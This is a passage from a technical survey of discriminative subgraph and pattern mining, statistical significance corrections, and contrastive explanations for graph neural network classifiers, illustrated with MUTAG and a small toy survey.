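Another problem with a subgraph search is that it can build the same fragment in many ways. In one fragment, for example, a carbon atom has a single bond to a nitrogen atom, which has a double bond to an oxygen atom. The search can start from the carbon–nitrogen bond and add the oxygen, or start from the nitrogen–oxygen bond and add the carbon. A fragment with ten bonds can be built in very many ways.

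gSpan, the graph miner that Yan and Han introduced, avoids this by giving each graph a unique code. It walks through the graph depth-first, numbers the nodes in the order it reaches them, and writes each edge as two node numbers followed by the first atom, the bond and the second atom. The three-atom fragment has four such codes, depending on where the walk starts and which way it turns:

```
from C:            (0, 1, C, –, N)  (1, 2, N, =, O)
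from O:            (0, 1, O, =, N)  (1, 2, N, –, C)
from N, C first:   (0, 1, N, –, C)  (0, 2, N, =, O)
from N, O first:   (0, 1, N, =, O)  (0, 2, N, –, C)
```

gSpan puts all codes in a fixed order, much like words in a dictionary, and treats the smallest as the fragment's official code. With atoms in alphabetical order, that is the code at the top. Two graphs have the same official code exactly when they are isomorphic.

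gSpan also restricts where a fragment can grow. A new node can attach only to the path that leads from the first node to the most recently added one, and an edge that closes a ring must start at the most recent node. If gSpan starts from N=O and adds the carbon, it gets the code in the bottom row. That code is not the smallest one for the fragment, so gSpan discards it and everything grown from it. This loses no fragments, because gSpan reaches the same one from C–N.

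Yan and Han used gSpan to find frequent subgraphs. Combined with the bound, it becomes an exact search for the most discriminative one:

1. List every pattern with one edge, along with the graphs that contain it and the places where it occurs.
2. Take a pattern from the list. If its code isn't the smallest for that graph, discard it.
3. Count the graphs in each class that contain the pattern, and calculate its score. If this is the best score so far, remember the pattern.
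4. Calculate the bound. If it doesn't exceed the best score so far, skip everything that extends the pattern.
5. Otherwise, go to each place where the pattern occurs, collect the edges that could extend it there, and put the extended patterns on the list.
6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Step 5 avoids most of the difficult containment tests. An extension can occur only where the smaller pattern does, so the program never has to search the whole dataset for it. This made gSpan much faster than an earlier program, FSG, which had taken ten minutes on 340 chemical compounds with a minimum support of 6.5%. gSpan took ten seconds on a similar computer.

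### Leap search

*Mining Significant Graph Patterns by Leap Search* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2008) found that branch and bound, the strategy in steps 3 and 4, can still be slow on graphs. The bound assumes that some extension keeps every graph in one class and loses every graph in the other. This is rare in practice, so the bound is usually far too optimistic. The search can then spend a long time among rare subgraphs with low scores, because there are many of them and the best score so far is too low to exclude them.

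Their alternative, leap search, relies on the similarity between neighbouring branches. Suppose the search has already explored all patterns grown from a fragment with one extra bond. If nearly every molecule that contains the fragment also has that bond wherever the fragment occurs, the branch without the bond will contain similar patterns with similar scores. Leap search skips this branch if the difference between the two branches is below a threshold in both classes. It also looks at common patterns first, starting with a minimum support of 100% and halving it until the best score stops improving. It then makes a final pass with no minimum.

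Yan and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets of compounds screened against cancer cells, sampling 500 active and 2,000 inactive compounds from each. With a threshold of 5%, leap search was up to 20 times as fast as branch and bound. On average, its best pattern scored 3.5% below the optimum on one measure and 2% below on information gain. Setting the threshold to zero in the final pass guarantees the optimum, and on a leukaemia dataset this was still much faster than branch and bound.

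A loss of 2% hardly matters for classification, but it may matter more for an explanation, because a fragment with a slightly lower score can be chemically different.

### Borders around the jumping patterns

Someone who wants every jumping pattern doesn't have to list them individually. Any pattern that contains one jumping pattern and is contained in another, both for the same class, is also a jumping pattern for that class. It occurs in that class because it is part of a pattern that occurs there, and it is absent from the other class because it extends a pattern that is absent there. Dong and Li used this kind of structure to describe large collections of patterns by their borders, which list only the smallest and largest patterns.

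In the survey, 21 patterns fit at least one refuser and no approver. The smallest are "single and male", "divorced with children", "primary education and single", "primary education with children", and "secondary education, single and without children". The largest are the full descriptions of the five refusers. These ten patterns determine the other eleven. Listing only the ten saves little here, but a row with 30 attributes contains over a billion patterns, and a border can represent most of them.

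However, borders don't record support. "Primary education with children" fits one person and "single and male" fits three, but both are on the same list.

### Letting a network choose the patterns

The methods above all score each pattern separately. Kojima and Karasuyama's Exact Subgraph Isomorphism Network (EIN) instead selects subgraphs while it trains a classifier on them. In principle, the network has one input for every subgraph in the training data, up to a size limit. The input is 1 if a graph contains that subgraph and 0 if not. A small vector of weights connects each input to the next layer. Training minimizes the classification error plus a penalty proportional to the length of each weight vector.

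This group-sparse penalty makes most of the vectors exactly zero. In each training step, the method adjusts a subgraph's weights to reduce the error, then shortens its weight vector by a fixed amount. If the vector is shorter than that amount, it becomes zero, and the subgraph drops out of the model. A subgraph whose weights are already zero stays out unless the gradient, which measures how much the error would fall if those weights changed, is larger than the penalty.

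EIN can't calculate this gradient for a million subgraphs at every step, so it uses a bound like the one for support difference. A subgraph's gradient is a sum over the graphs that contain it, and each graph contributes a positive or a negative amount. An extension occurs in only some of these graphs. Its gradient has the largest possible magnitude if it keeps all the positive contributions and loses all the negative ones, or the reverse. If that magnitude is smaller than the penalty, no extension can enter the model, and EIN skips the whole branch of gSpan's search. The skipped subgraphs would have had zero weights, so skipping them doesn't change the trained network.

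Kojima and Karasuyama compared EIN with seven graph neural networks. The accuracy for the GNNs below is the highest of the seven:

| Dataset | Subgraphs up to ten edges | Subgraphs kept | EIN accuracy | Best GNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BZR | 112,944 | 79 | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| COX2 | 76,120 | 83 | 81.4% | 80.5% |
| DHFR | 108,124 | 121 | 82.8% | 77.1% |
| ENZYMES | 1,133,298 | 101 | 65.5% | 75.5% |
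| ToxCast | 72,734 | 74 | 61.8% | 60.9% |
| SIDER | 101,965 | 202 | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| Cycle | 31,953 | 4 | 100% | 53.2% |
| Cycle_XOR | 40,627 | 51 | 99.8% | 74.5% |

On average, EIN visited between 0.01% and 19% of the subgraphs in each dataset, but it was still slower to train than ordinary GNNs. On most of the real datasets, its lead is smaller than the variation between runs, which suggests it is about as accurate as a GNN. It did worse on ENZYMES, perhaps because the GNNs also used continuous measurements of each node, which EIN ignores.

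EIN's advantage is clearer on the two artificial datasets at the bottom. In Cycle, one class contains a motif with a closed path of eight nodes, and the other contains one with a closed path of nine. All seven GNNs performed close to chance. Cycle_XOR is a parity problem like the lamp with two switches, in which a graph is positive if it contains exactly one of the two motifs. EIN can learn this rule because its later layers can combine the presence of one subgraph with the absence of another.

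Cycle_XOR is easier than pure parity, though. Kojima and Karasuyama fitted a decision tree to EIN's predictions, and the tree first splits on a fragment that both motifs share. That fragment occurs in every positive graph but only half of the negative graphs, so it helps distinguish the classes on its own and gives the search a starting point. The result doesn't show that EIN would find a parity rule whose parts are all individually uninformative.

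A chemist can read through a hundred or so subgraphs, but the subgraphs alone don't explain the classifier, because the later layers can combine them in complicated ways. The list may also contain redundant fragments. Two fragments that occur in exactly the same graphs receive identical updates, so the penalty keeps both or neither.

### Learning patterns without listing them

EIN still enumerates subgraphs, though it skips most of them. *Finding Interpretable Class-Specific Patterns through Efficient Neural Search* (Walter, Fischer and Vreeken, 2024) avoids enumeration entirely with DiffNaps, a neural network for tables of ones and zeros. DiffNaps is designed for biological data, where a table may have hundreds of thousands of columns.

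Each hidden neuron in DiffNaps represents a pattern. Its weights lie between 0 and 1, and during training the network treats each weight as the probability that a feature belongs to the pattern. On every pass, it draws ones and zeros with these probabilities to get a definite set of features. The neuron switches on if the row contains enough of these features. The network is trained both to reconstruct the row and to predict its class from the active patterns. Reconstruction alone would favour patterns that are common everywhere, while classification favours those that differ between classes. Further penalties keep the patterns short and push the weights towards 0 or 1. After training, Walter and colleagues round the weights to read off the patterns and use the classifier's weights to assign each pattern to a class.

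The DiffNaps paper reports that the method scales to hundreds of thousands of features, copes with noise, and gives short, accurate class descriptions on three biological problems, including breast cancer genomics. In the paper's artificial data, each class had ten patterns of its own, with 5 to 15 features each, and all classes shared another 20 patterns. The scoring gave partial credit for patterns that the network recovered incompletely. But *DiffVersify*, which presents a later method of the same kind, finds that its predecessors tend to discover too few patterns as the noise and the number of features increase.

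DiffNaps has no equivalent of the bound, so it can't guarantee that it has found the best pattern. The patterns it reports can also differ from those it uses. Walter and colleagues define a row as containing a pattern only if it has all of the pattern's features, but a neuron can switch on when only some of them are present. If a neuron with ten features switched on for any five of them, the support of the ten-feature pattern would greatly understate how often the network uses that neuron. Anyone who uses such a pattern as an explanation should check how many features the neuron needs.

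### How easily chance produces a pattern

Exact search finds the best pattern in the data, but a large enough search finds good patterns in random data too. Fisher's exact test is the usual test for a single pattern. It keeps fixed the number of instances in each class and the number that contain the pattern, and computes the probability (the p-value) that randomly assigned labels would give an association at least as strong as the one observed. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

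"Single and male" covers three people, all refusers. There are 364 ways to choose three people from 14, and 10 ways to choose three from the five refusers, so the one-sided p-value is 10/364, or 0.027, which would count as significant on its own.

But the search picked "single and male" from all the patterns in the table, and with many tests some patterns will have low p-values by luck. A million independent tests at the 0.05 level can produce 50,000 false discoveries. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (Sugiyama, Llinares López and colleagues, 2014) reports that subgraph mining often involves billions of tests.

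The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of any false discovery at or below 5%. Of the 143 possible patterns in the survey, 103 occur in at least one person, so the threshold becomes 0.05/103, or 0.000485. Even a pattern that covered all five refusers and nobody else would fail, because its p-value, the lowest possible for "no", would be 1/2002, or 0.0004995.

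STUCCO, Bay and Pazzani's program for mining contrast sets, allots half of the 5% to patterns with one condition, a quarter to patterns with two, an eighth to patterns with three, and so on, then divides each share among the candidates of that length. The threshold is therefore stricter for longer patterns, because their share is smaller and there are usually more of them. This is sensible if one expects simple differences between the classes, but it makes a real combination of five or six conditions very hard to establish. Kralj Novak and colleagues point out that, by default, the other methods in their survey didn't correct for multiple tests and so had a high risk of false discoveries.

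### Counting only patterns that could pass

A better correction uses the fact that rare patterns can't reach a low p-value. If only two people have a pattern, its p-value is lowest when both are refusers. Even then it is 10/91, or about 0.11, so the pattern could never pass a test at 0.05.

| People who hold the pattern | Lowest possible p-value for "no" | Patterns held by at least this many |
|---|---|---|
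| 1 | 5/14 = 0.36 | 103 |
| 2 | 10/91 = 0.11 | 52 |
| 3 | 10/364 = 0.027 | 25 |
| 4 | 5/1001 = 0.005 | 14 |
| 5 | 1/2002 = 0.0005 | 7 |

The statistician Robert Tarone realised that a pattern that can't pass the test can't cause a false discovery, so the correction for multiple testing doesn't need to count it. This is valid because a pattern's lowest possible p-value depends only on how many instances contain it and on the sizes of the classes. One can therefore decide which patterns to test without looking at which class each instance belongs to.

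The threshold and the number of testable patterns depend on each other, so the method has to find a number k such that at most k patterns can reach a p-value of 0.05/k. In the survey, k = 10 is too small, because 14 patterns could just reach the threshold of 0.005. With k = 11, the threshold is 0.0045, and only the seven patterns held by five or more people can reach it. (Patterns held by more than five people are also counted as able to reach 1/2002, which is cautious.) The method then tests these seven patterns and divides 0.05 by seven instead of 103.

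None of the seven patterns passes. "Male" comes closest, with a p-value of 0.13. "Single and male" can't be tested because three people are too few. Fourteen answers are not enough for a search of this size to establish anything.

Tarone's idea was hard to apply to pattern mining at first because it requires knowing how many patterns are testable. Terada and colleagues solved this for combinations of items with a method called LAMP, which they used to find combinations of proteins that regulate genes. They noticed that the testable patterns are exactly those above a certain frequency, so an ordinary frequent-pattern miner can list them. *Fast Statistical Assessment for Combinatorial Hypotheses Based on Frequent Itemset Mining* (Minato, Uno and colleagues, 2014) made LAMP faster, and Sugiyama and colleagues extended the approach to subgraphs. Their search starts with a low frequency and stops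 as soon as it has found more patterns than that frequency allows. It then raises the frequency by one and tries again.

This also gives a principled way to set the minimum support. In MUTAG, with subgraphs of up to four nodes, a fragment must occur in at least 8 of the 188 compounds to be testable. With subgraphs of up to 13 nodes, it must occur in at least 14, because the search includes many more candidates. The user chooses only the significance level and the maximum subgraph size, and the data then determine the minimum support.

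Sugiyama and colleagues compared Tarone's method with the Bonferroni correction on eight datasets. On MUTAG, ENZYMES and a larger protein dataset, Tarone's method found thousands of significant subgraphs that the Bonferroni correction missed. On PTC, which records whether compounds cause cancer in rats, the Bonferroni correction found no significant subgraphs once the search allowed more than six nodes, while Tarone's method still found between two and four.

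With all such corrections, whether a pattern counts as significant depends partly on what else the researcher decided to look for. In another of their datasets, NCI220, some subgraphs of 10 or 11 nodes were significant under Tarone's method if the search stopped at that size, but not if it also allowed larger ones, even though the fragments and their counts were the same. A report of a significant pattern should therefore give the limits of the search.

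### Shuffling the labels

Tarone's method still counts each pattern as a separate test, although many patterns overlap heavily. Potin and colleagues found that in MUTAG, about 12 fragments on average occur in exactly the same molecules. These fragments all pass or fail together, so counting them as 12 tests instead of one makes the threshold too strict.

A permutation test handles this automatically. It shuffles the labels at random to remove any real connection between patterns and classes, runs the whole search again, and records the lowest p-value. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how low that p-value tends to be by chance. The corrected threshold is the value that only 5% of these lowest p-values fall below. It remains valid when patterns overlap, because they overlap in the shuffled data too.

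The survey is small enough to check every shuffle, since there are only 2,002 ways to choose which five people say no. In 592 of them, at least one pattern has a p-value as low as that of "single and male". The chance of finding a pattern this good by luck is therefore 30%, and this is the number to report, rather than the pattern's own p-value of 0.027. Multiplying 0.027 by the 25 patterns that could reach it would give 0.69, which is more than twice as large because it ignores the overlaps between patterns.

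The drawback is computing time, because repeating a one-hour search 1,000 times would take six weeks. Sugiyama and colleagues made this feasible by shuffling only for the testable subgraphs. Shuffling raised the number of significant fragments in PTC from 2–4 to 3–8. Llinares-López, Sugiyama and colleagues then developed an algorithm for permutation tests that needs much less time and memory (*Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing*, 2015).

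These methods all produce long lists. Thousands of significant fragments in a dataset of 188 molecules must mostly be variants of a few patterns. Walter and colleagues complain that significance testing in general often returns tens of thousands of redundant patterns, even on small datasets.

### Testing on data the search has not seen

A simpler approach is to split the data, search for patterns in one part without any correction, and then test only the best ones on the other part. If the search returns 20 patterns, the correction is for 20 tests, however many candidates the search considered. This also works for leap search, EIN and DiffNaps, where it is hard to say how many patterns the method has effectively tried.

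Splitting the data leaves fewer instances in each part. Splitting MUTAG in half, for example, leaves about 94 compounds for the search and 94 for the test, and a fragment that occurs in 14 compounds overall will occur in about seven in each half. Tarone's method and permutation tests use all the data for both the search and the test, so they are better suited to small datasets.

*Selective inference* is a compromise that uses the same data to find and test a pattern, but accounts for the pattern having been chosen for its score. It compares the pattern's score only with its scores in random datasets where the search would have picked the same pattern, rather than in all random datasets. *Selective Inference Approach for Statistically Sound Predictive Pattern Mining* (2016) shows how to do this when there are extremely many patterns, by identifying whole branches of patterns that could not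 have affected the choice.

Held-out data protect against patterns found by chance, but not against a flaw that the whole dataset shares. If a laboratory tested most of the active compounds in one batch and the inactive ones in another, any difference between the batches will appear in both the data used for the search and the held-out data.

### When one class has larger instances

A difference in graph size between the classes is the most common flaw of this kind in graph data. A larger graph has more places where a fragment could occur, so almost every small fragment will be more common in the class with larger graphs.

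Suppose a fragment has a 2% chance of occurring at each atom, regardless of class. In molecules with 20 atoms its support will be about 33%, and in molecules with 40 atoms about 55%. With 500 molecules of each size, the probability of such a difference arising by chance is less than one in a billion. The pattern would pass every test above, including the test on held-out data, because the difference is real, but it is due only to the size of the molecules. Longer documents contain more phrases, so text has the same problem.

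Graph sizes vary widely in some of the datasets. Sugiyama and colleagues report that the graphs in their larger protein dataset have 30 to 5,748 nodes, and those in NCI1, a set of compounds tested against cancer, have 4 to 462. MUTAG's molecules are more similar in size, with 10 to 28 atoms.

One remedy is to compare only graphs of similar size. A permutation test can shuffle labels within size groups, so that large graphs exchange labels only with other large graphs. The shuffled data then have the same difference in size between the classes as the real data, so a fragment stands out only if its frequency differs between the classes by more than size alone would predict. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test also compares graphs within size groups, but it combines the counts from each group into one result instead of shuffling labels.

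Comparing only molecules of equal size can overcorrect if the pattern itself makes the graph larger. Three benzene rings fused in a row contain 14 carbon atoms, so molecules with this structure tend to be large. If fused rings cause mutations, mutagens will be larger for that reason, and the comparison will hide part of the effect. It also helps to compare the fragment with others that are about as common overall. If most of them show a similar difference between the classes, size is the likely reason, but if the fused rings stand out, size can't be the whole explanation.

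## Explaining one class rather than another

If a fragment passes all the tests in the previous section, it is more common among mutagens, and molecule size doesn't account for the difference. People then tend to offer it as the reason why a molecule is a mutagen rather than harmless. The philosopher Peter Lipton illustrates the value of such a contrast with a car that belches thick black smoke. A full list of the causes wouldn't help the owner much, because many of them also make the car run normally, and removing one might only stop the engine. It is more useful to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a GNN pools information from every atom in a molecule, so a full account of a prediction would mention nearly everything, while an account of why it predicted one class rather than the other can be narrower.

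### Lipton's difference condition

*Contrastive Explanation* (Lipton, 1990) starts from the view that we explain something by giving its causes. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that didn't. The same fact can need different explanations for different foils. In Lipton's *Making a Difference*, a drought explains why India has a famine this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why India, rather than another country with the same drought, has a famine, but India's lack of food reserves might.

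*Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) quotes Lipton's difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one has to name something that caused P and had no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. For example, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he, rather than Jones, developed paresis (a late complication of the disease) if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it no longer explains why Smith rather than Jones developed it.

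David Lewis had proposed a different condition, that the explanation must be something that caused the fact and would not have caused the foil. Lipton objects with a case in which Monash and Oxford both invite Lewis and he goes to Monash. The Monash invitation caused his trip and would not have caused a trip to Oxford, so it meets Lewis's condition. But it doesn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford, because Oxford invited him too.

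### How far a jumping pattern meets the condition

Let M be a mutagen, N a harmless molecule, and P a jumping pattern for mutagens that M contains. The argument that P explains why M rather than N is a mutagen has four premises:

1. M contains P.
2. N does not contain P.
3. The absence of P from N corresponds to its presence in M.
4. P is a cause of M being a mutagen.

Mining establishes the first two premises. The second holds for every harmless molecule in the dataset, but the first holds only for mutagens that contain P. If 10% of mutagens contain P, the other 90% need a different explanation. The third premise is usually unproblematic, because the same fragment is present in one molecule and absent from the other.

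Mining doesn't establish the fourth premise. P may merely accompany the cause. In the survey of 14 people, all the married people approve, but they might also be older, and their age might be why they approve. P may even be an effect. Lipton points out that a star's speed of recession explains its red shift and not the other way round, even though the red shift is our evidence for the speed. "Takes insulin" separates diabetics from other patients very well, but it doesn't explain why they have diabetes. A pattern in a model's input can't be an effect of the prediction, but it may still merely accompany the cause.

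Lipton compares his condition to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. If two cases share every possible cause except one, and only the case with that factor shows the effect, we may infer that the factor is a cause. Two molecules from a dataset usually differ in many ways, so they don't meet Mill's requirement. When several fragments occur in exactly the same molecules, as in MUTAG, the first three premises are equally true of each fragment. Lipton leaves open how to handle several differences at once.

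He also suggests that Jones is only a stand-in. Ideally, we would compare Smith with paresis to Smith without it, but that is impossible. We can, however, run a trained model again on an edited molecule. This lets us test the fourth premise for predictions, though testing it for true labels requires a laboratory.

### Typical and distinguishing patterns

A pattern can be typical of a class, meaning that most members contain it, without distinguishing that class from another. Carbon rings, for example, are typical of both mutagens and non-mutagens. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports that an earlier method, GCExplainer, still gives aromatic carbon rings as possible explanations for the mutagenic class, along with the nitro group.

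Whether this is a mistake depends on the foil. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but we normally explain the fire by the spark alone, because the oxygen was already there. The ring may be like the oxygen. It can't explain why the GNN treats this molecule differently from another molecule with a ring, but it could be the right explanation if the foil has a nitro group and no ring.

The harmless class raises another problem. *GNNInterpreter* found no special pattern in the graphs it generated for non-mutagens, so perhaps a molecule counts as harmless simply because it lacks something. An explanation would then have to identify which absence matters. Lavelle and colleagues discuss milk that went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The milk would also have stayed fresh if the Queen had put it back, but nobody would blame her. Similarly, every harmless molecule in a dataset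 lacks, by definition, every jumping pattern for mutagens, and there may be thousands of these patterns.

Lavelle and colleagues argue that the question being asked determines which absences are explanatory. If the foil is a mutagen that differs from the harmless molecule only by a nitro group, the missing nitro group is the relevant absence. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* instead treats detoxifying substructures as the patterns of the non-mutagenic class, so the explanation cites something the molecule has.

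### Choosing the comparison group with GNNAnatomy

Fused rings may distinguish the mutagens in one group of molecules, while nitro groups may distinguish those in another. Lu and colleagues built their system, GNNAnatomy, around this idea. It lets users choose a group of graphs to explain.

GNNAnatomy describes each graph by its graphlets, which are small connected subgraphs. If node types are ignored, graphlets have 2 shapes with three nodes, 6 with four and 21 with five, 29 in total. The system samples subgraphs of each size and records the share with each shape. These shares measure how common a shape is within a graph, while support depends only on whether each graph contains it.

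The user then sees a map of all the graphs. The horizontal axis summarises how the GNN represents each graph internally, and the vertical axis summarises the graph's 29 graphlet frequencies. If graphs from two classes are far apart horizontally but close vertically, the GNN represents them differently even though their overall shapes are similar. The user can circle such a group to look for the subtle difference.

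For the chosen group, GNNAnatomy ranks the graphlets by the absolute Spearman correlation between each graphlet's frequency and the GNN's predicted probability for one of the classes. Spearman correlation compares the order of the graphs on the two measures, so the relationship doesn't need to be linear.

Lu and colleagues tried this on three datasets, with a GNN that started from the number of neighbours of each node and had no information about atom types:

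| Dataset and group | GNN accuracy on dataset | Top graphlet | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-Binary, clearly different graphs | 95.5% | Branching shape | −0.74 |
| Reddit-Binary, similar graphs | 95.5% | Densely linked shape | 0.67 |
| MUTAG, clearly different graphs | 81.9% | Six-node ring (added by hand) | 0.68 |
| BA-2Motif, all graphs | 100% | Triangle | 0.79 |

Reddit-Binary represents threads as graphs, with users as nodes and replies as edges. The classes are question-and-answer threads and general discussions. To save computing time, Lu and colleagues used only the 554 threads with fewer than 100 users, of which 453 were discussions. Always guessing "discussion" would give 82% accuracy. In the first group, the branching shape was more common in discussions. GNNExplainer's motif for discussions has one node and one edge fewer. It is typical of discussions but doesn't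 distinguish them, because it is also common in question-and-answer threads.

Lu and colleagues infer that the GNN uses the branching shape for most threads and switches to the densely linked shape when threads look alike. Two correlations in two groups are weak evidence for this switch, because a single fixed calculation could produce both. They also limited the first group to threads that the GNN classified with high confidence. This selection can strengthen a correlation, and they didn't correct the reported values for it.

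In MUTAG, the top-ranked ring illustrates the difference between typical and distinguishing patterns. Non-mutagens tend to have one ring and mutagens several fused rings, so the number of rings distinguishes the classes. But mutagens have a lower ring frequency, because fusing more rings creates many other six-node subgraphs. Lu and colleagues confirmed this with artificial graphs of one to seven rings. Molecules with more rings are also larger, however, so the GNN might be responding to size.

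They also say that the second and third graphlets correspond to nitro groups. This is doubtful because, without atom types, the nitrogen in a nitro group is just a node with three neighbours, and so is any ring carbon with something attached.

In BA-2Motif, Lu and colleagues conclude that the GNN relies on the triangle rather than the whole house, since a triangle is enough to tell the classes apart. That is plausible, but the edge that creates the triangle also creates the square below it and adds one to the edge count, so we can't tell from the correlation which of these the GNN uses.

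### Estimating removal with a second model

GNNAnatomy also estimates how removing a graphlet would change the GNN's output. It sets the graphlet's frequency to zero and adjusts the frequencies of related graphlets. For example, removing the four-node star also removes the five-node star, which contains it. A second neural network, the surrogate, then predicts the GNN's output from the adjusted frequencies. In BA-2Motif, removing the triangle lowered confidence in the house class by 0.31 on average. If the GNN was nearly certain to begin with, it would still classify most of these graphs as houses.

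Lu and colleagues checked the surrogate by removing a ring-shaped graphlet from the actual MUTAG graphs. The resulting graphlet frequencies had an average cosine similarity of 0.9996 with the adjusted ones, where 1 means two lists of numbers are proportional. The GNN's probabilities for the edited graphs had a similarity of 0.9449 with the surrogate's.

These figures are less reassuring than they look. Lu and colleagues looked for edits that would match the adjusted frequencies, so the first figure mainly shows that such edits exist. The second figure can be high even when the GNN and the surrogate predict different classes. If the GNN gives a molecule a 58% chance of being a mutagen and the surrogate gives it 42%, the similarity is still 0.95. The similarity was 0.9939 on unedited MUTAG graphs, so the surrogate is less accurate on edited graphs, where it is needed. The check also covered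 only one kind of graphlet in one dataset.

A more basic limit is that the surrogate may rely on a different graphlet from the one the GNN uses. If two graphlets usually occur together, a surrogate can imitate the GNN's predictions using either one. Lu and colleagues criticise other explanation methods for adding a second machine learning model that people have to trust, but the surrogate has the same drawback. Running the GNN on edited graphs, as they did for the check, avoids this drawback.

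### Two classes at a time

With three or more classes, a prediction has several possible foils. Suppose every graph in class A contains motifs X and Y, every graph in class B contains Y and Z, and every graph in class C contains X and Z. For a graph in class A, X explains why it is in A rather than B, and Y explains why it is in A rather than C. No single motif is enough to answer "Why A?", because X also occurs in C and Y also occurs in B.

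For a trained GNN, the same question becomes which edges to mask so that its prediction changes from A to B specifically. Answering it requires approximating the boundary between A and B in the space where the GNN represents whole graphs. A second network then learns to select a subgraph that stays on A's side by itself, while the rest of the graph falls on B's side. With three classes built like these, the method correctly selects X when comparing A with B, and Y when comparing A with C.

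This is useful for debugging. If a chemist expected the model to predict class B, an explanation of why it predicted A rather than C could point to the wrong part of the molecule.

### What two cases share and what one lacks

The examples so far include only the difference between two cases, but a difference often makes sense only together with what the cases share. In *Can You Tell the Difference?*, Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) state both parts for systems that reason from stated facts and rules. In their example, a candidate gets a job interview if she is qualified and has published in a journal. Leading a research group or having funding makes someone qualified, and postdocs can't lead groups. Alice leads a group, has funding and has published in a journal. Bob is a postdoc who has published somewhere that isn't a journal.

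Explaining the two outcomes separately can give mismatched reasons. Alice got an interview because she leads a group and has a journal article, while Bob would have got one if he had funding and his publication were in a journal. A contrastive explanation uses the same pattern for both:

- **Shared part:** the person has published somewhere.
- **Difference:** the place of publication is a journal, and the person has funding.

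The whole pattern must be true of Alice and, given the rules, enough to get her an interview. The shared part must also be true of Bob, and adding the difference to Bob's facts must get him an interview. Nothing in the pattern may be superfluous for Alice's result.

A third part, the conflict set, lists known facts about Bob that would have to be given up. It is empty here, but if the difference were that Alice leads a group, the set would contain the fact that Bob is a postdoc. Koopmann and colleagues prefer a small difference, a large shared part and few conflicts, but improving one of these can worsen another. The explanation based on leading a group has a larger shared part than the one based on funding, but it has a conflict.

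The basic definition also allows a useless explanation, in which the difference is that Alice got an interview. Similarly, a whole molecule can count as a jumping pattern for its own class. One remedy is to allow only explicitly stated facts, and another is to require the largest possible shared part.

In a molecular version, two molecules might share a carbon ring but differ by a nitro group on it. The explanation can then include the ring without claiming that it separates the classes. Koopmann and colleagues can prove that adding the difference would change Bob's outcome because they know the rules. A mined pattern comes with no such rules, so one has to test the model or the molecule to find out whether adding the difference changes the class.

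### Whether contrasts help people

People don't always prefer contrastive explanations. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 698 people in the US. Each participant read about one of six automated decisions, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and ranked six explanations of it. Overall, participants ranked a complete explanation, which listed all the causes, highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference.

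The ratings depended on the context, though. For the refused loan, people most liked being told what would have got the loan approved, or how they differed from a successful applicant. When a driving app predicted a late arrival, people rated a comparison with the user's own earlier trips about as highly as the complete explanation. People were rating short texts about imagined decisions, so the ratings don't show which explanation they understood best.

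*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) measures learning instead. Its 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. They did 5 tasks alone, then 14 with or without help from a simulated AI, then another 5 alone. The AI was right about 71% of the time. One group saw ordinary explanations of its suggestion, and three saw contrasts with another exercise. The scores below are adjusted for performance on the first five tasks:

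| Help during the 14 tasks | Share correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the exercise most people would wrongly choose | 47% |

The last group did significantly better than the group with ordinary explanations, but by less than half a question out of five. Its advantage over the random contrast was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), which suggests but does not establish that the choice of foil matters. The contrasts also relied on a model trained on an expert's choices, which is a firmer basis than a mined pattern.

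Contrasts didn't make people more accurate while the AI was helping them. Accuracy was 56% with the predicted foil and 58% with ordinary explanations. Contrasts didn't make people more sceptical either. When the AI was wrong, both groups followed it 58% of the time. The foil was also wrong in those cases, so the contrast never drew attention to the right answer.

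## Mining a classifier's predictions and internal activity

Most of the patterns so far separate examples by their true labels, so they describe the data. To describe a model, one can run the same searches but label each example by the class the model predicts, whether that prediction was right, or whether a group of units inside the network is active.

The survey of 14 people shows how much the choice of labels matters. Suppose a crude model predicts that every man refuses and every woman approves. It is right about ten people and wrong about four. The table gives each pattern's support in the two groups:

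| Pattern | Refusers / approvers | Predicted "no" / "yes" | Wrong / right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 4/5, 3/9 | 7/7, 0/7 | 3/4, 4/10 |
| Married | 0/5, 4/9 | 2/7, 2/7 | 2/4, 2/10 |
| Married and male | 0/5, 2/9 | 2/7, 0/7 | 2/4, 0/10 |

"Married" is a jumping pattern for the approvers, but it is equally common in both predicted classes because the model ignores marital status. "Married and male" covers half of the errors and none of the correct predictions.

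A pattern that separates the predicted classes describes how the model behaves on these instances, including its mistakes, but it doesn't show that the prediction depends on the whole pattern. For example, "married and male" occurs only among the predicted refusers, but the prediction depends only on "male". The model can label any number of new instances, which makes it easier to rule out chance as the explanation for a pattern. But if a model is 98% accurate, its predictions are nearly the same as the true labels, so both produce nearly the same patterns. Only the instances where the predicted and true labels differ can show whether a pattern describes the model or just the data.

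Patterns in the errors show where a model fails, but not why. The crude model misclassifies married men because it doesn't use marital status, so an error pattern can contain a feature the model doesn't use. An apparent error may also come from a wrong label in the data. Patterns of internal activity show that the network represents some difference between instances, but later layers may not use it.

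### Words that go with errors

*Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) introduces PREMISE, a method for finding error patterns in text. PREMISE treats each text as a set of words and looks for combinations that are more common in one of two groups, such as wrong and right predictions. A pattern can include alternatives, such as "what" together with exactly one of "color", "colors" and "colour".

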